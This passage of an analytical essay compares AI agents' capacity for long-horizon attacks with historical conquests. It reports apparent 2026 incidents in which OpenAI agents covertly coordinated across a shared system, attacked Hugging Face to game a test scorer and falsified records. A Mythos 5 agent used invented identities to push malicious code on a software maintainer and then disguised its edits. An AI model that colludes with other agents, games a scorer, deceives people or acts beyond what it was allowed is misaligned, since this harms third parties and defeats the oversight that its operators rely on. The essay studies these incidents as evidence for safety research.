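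If the steps were independent, an agent would need to succeed at each one about 98.4 per cent of the time, counting retries, to finish 32 steps in six attempts out of ten. Six successes in ten attempts are strong evidence that language models can join familiar steps into long chains, but they are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent. The rate also depends on how much computing the tester pays for. According to The Decoder, results kept improving as the models used more.

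Cyber work suits language models unusually well. The training data is rich because people have published an enormous number of manuals, bug reports and accounts of past attacks. Feedback is also quick and clear, since a command usually works or fails within seconds and the agent can then try another. This makes the task like the combination lock whose dials click. Evren had no such feedback during the year he spent sounding out his fellow commanders.

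The simulated networks are easier still. AISI says they have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure that a route through each network existed, whereas de Soto had no assurance that there was a way to succeed in Florida.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 many of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake.

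*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some agents then found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared system. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 took part in the attack. Their main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could be marked as passing tasks they could not do.

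The agents divided up the work. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of them on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with that agent. The agents also developed conventions for claiming a job and for telling others to stop. Some ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would be useful to the rest. According to Wijk and colleagues, the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

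So no single agent had to join all the steps, just as Cortés did not have to manage the warriors and porters of Tlaxcala. The agents also had an advantage over Cortés and his allies because they all had the same goal from the start.

The agents' foresight was poor in one important respect. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they did not simply submit it, because they expected the scorer to read their records and disqualify anyone who had obtained the answer in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The agents could have cheated successfully on the first night. Instead they worked for days, and attacked Hugging Face, because they wrongly predicted how someone else would react. One would expect this weakness in agents that simulate other people's reactions badly.

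Nobody stopped the attack while it was happening. It faded on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended, and the investigators do not know why so many ended then. OpenAI says it found on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, that its agents were probably responsible.

The evidence also has gaps. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long records to review, so they relied heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the records they checked contained small falsifications by the agents. The 700 agents were also a small fraction of the tens of thousands in the test. The case shows what a very large group of agents can do when a few of them find a way to communicate, but it is much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave alone.

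### The 122 test runs

Later the same month, AISI had an incident of its own. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave seven models a cyber security challenge, in 122 runs altogether. It let the agents use the live internet and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

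Most of the actions were part of one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get malicious code into a real, publicly used software project. The agent looked up who maintained the project and used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It had no instructions to deceive anyone. One agent also left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

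People stopped it at several points. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who received a suspicious file opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and shut down every run within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on somebody being alert. Scientific American reports that the agents did not break out of AISI's protected test environment, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access.

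The conditions were also unusual because in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by the permitted route. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI can't yet tell when the agents recognized that they were dealing with real people. The figure of 10 in 122 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary use.

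In September AISI reported on a safer version of the experiment that also simulated everything outside the test. GPT-6 Astra, a later and more capable OpenAI model, attempted unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Did the agents remember or foresee?

The Mythos 5 agent's plan had a close precedent. In 2024 an engineer discovered malicious code in XZ Utils, a widely used program. Someone had spent more than two years gaining the trust of its maintainer, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed him to accept help. Many people wrote about the case, so it was very probably in Mythos 5's training data. The agent may have worked out for itself how a maintainer would respond to several apparent strangers who all wanted the same change, or it may have followed accounts of the XZ case, and the plan would look the same either way.

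Its response to the public challenge is slightly better evidence of foresight, because it could not have planned for that obstacle in detail. But people also cover their tracks in many stories, so it may have learned that step from them.

The best evidence comes from the agents that attacked Hugging Face. They warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own tasks, because they expected the scorer to penalize them for it later. They were giving up something useful because of a predicted reaction to an action nobody had yet taken, which fits the definition of counterfactual simulation even though the prediction was wrong. The warning also looks less like a remembered plan, since few published stories can have involved this particular scorer. However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always accurately describe what produced its actions.

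A more decisive test would put an agent in a situation where the remembered plan fails and it can succeed only by working out the consequences. *OMEGA* did something like this in mathematics, and the model mostly failed, but it was a small model from 2024. Repeating the test with 2026 agents would be more informative on this point than another successful break-in.

These agents used deception, division of labour and other people's property to pass tests, not to seize political power. The East India Company's men often had equally limited aims, but they also had to find soldiers, collect taxes and keep Bengal after they had won it. An agent in a cyber security test can stop as soon as it has the right answer. None of these tests measures whether an agent could keep control of something it had seized, which Cortés failed to do when he lost Tenochtitlan.
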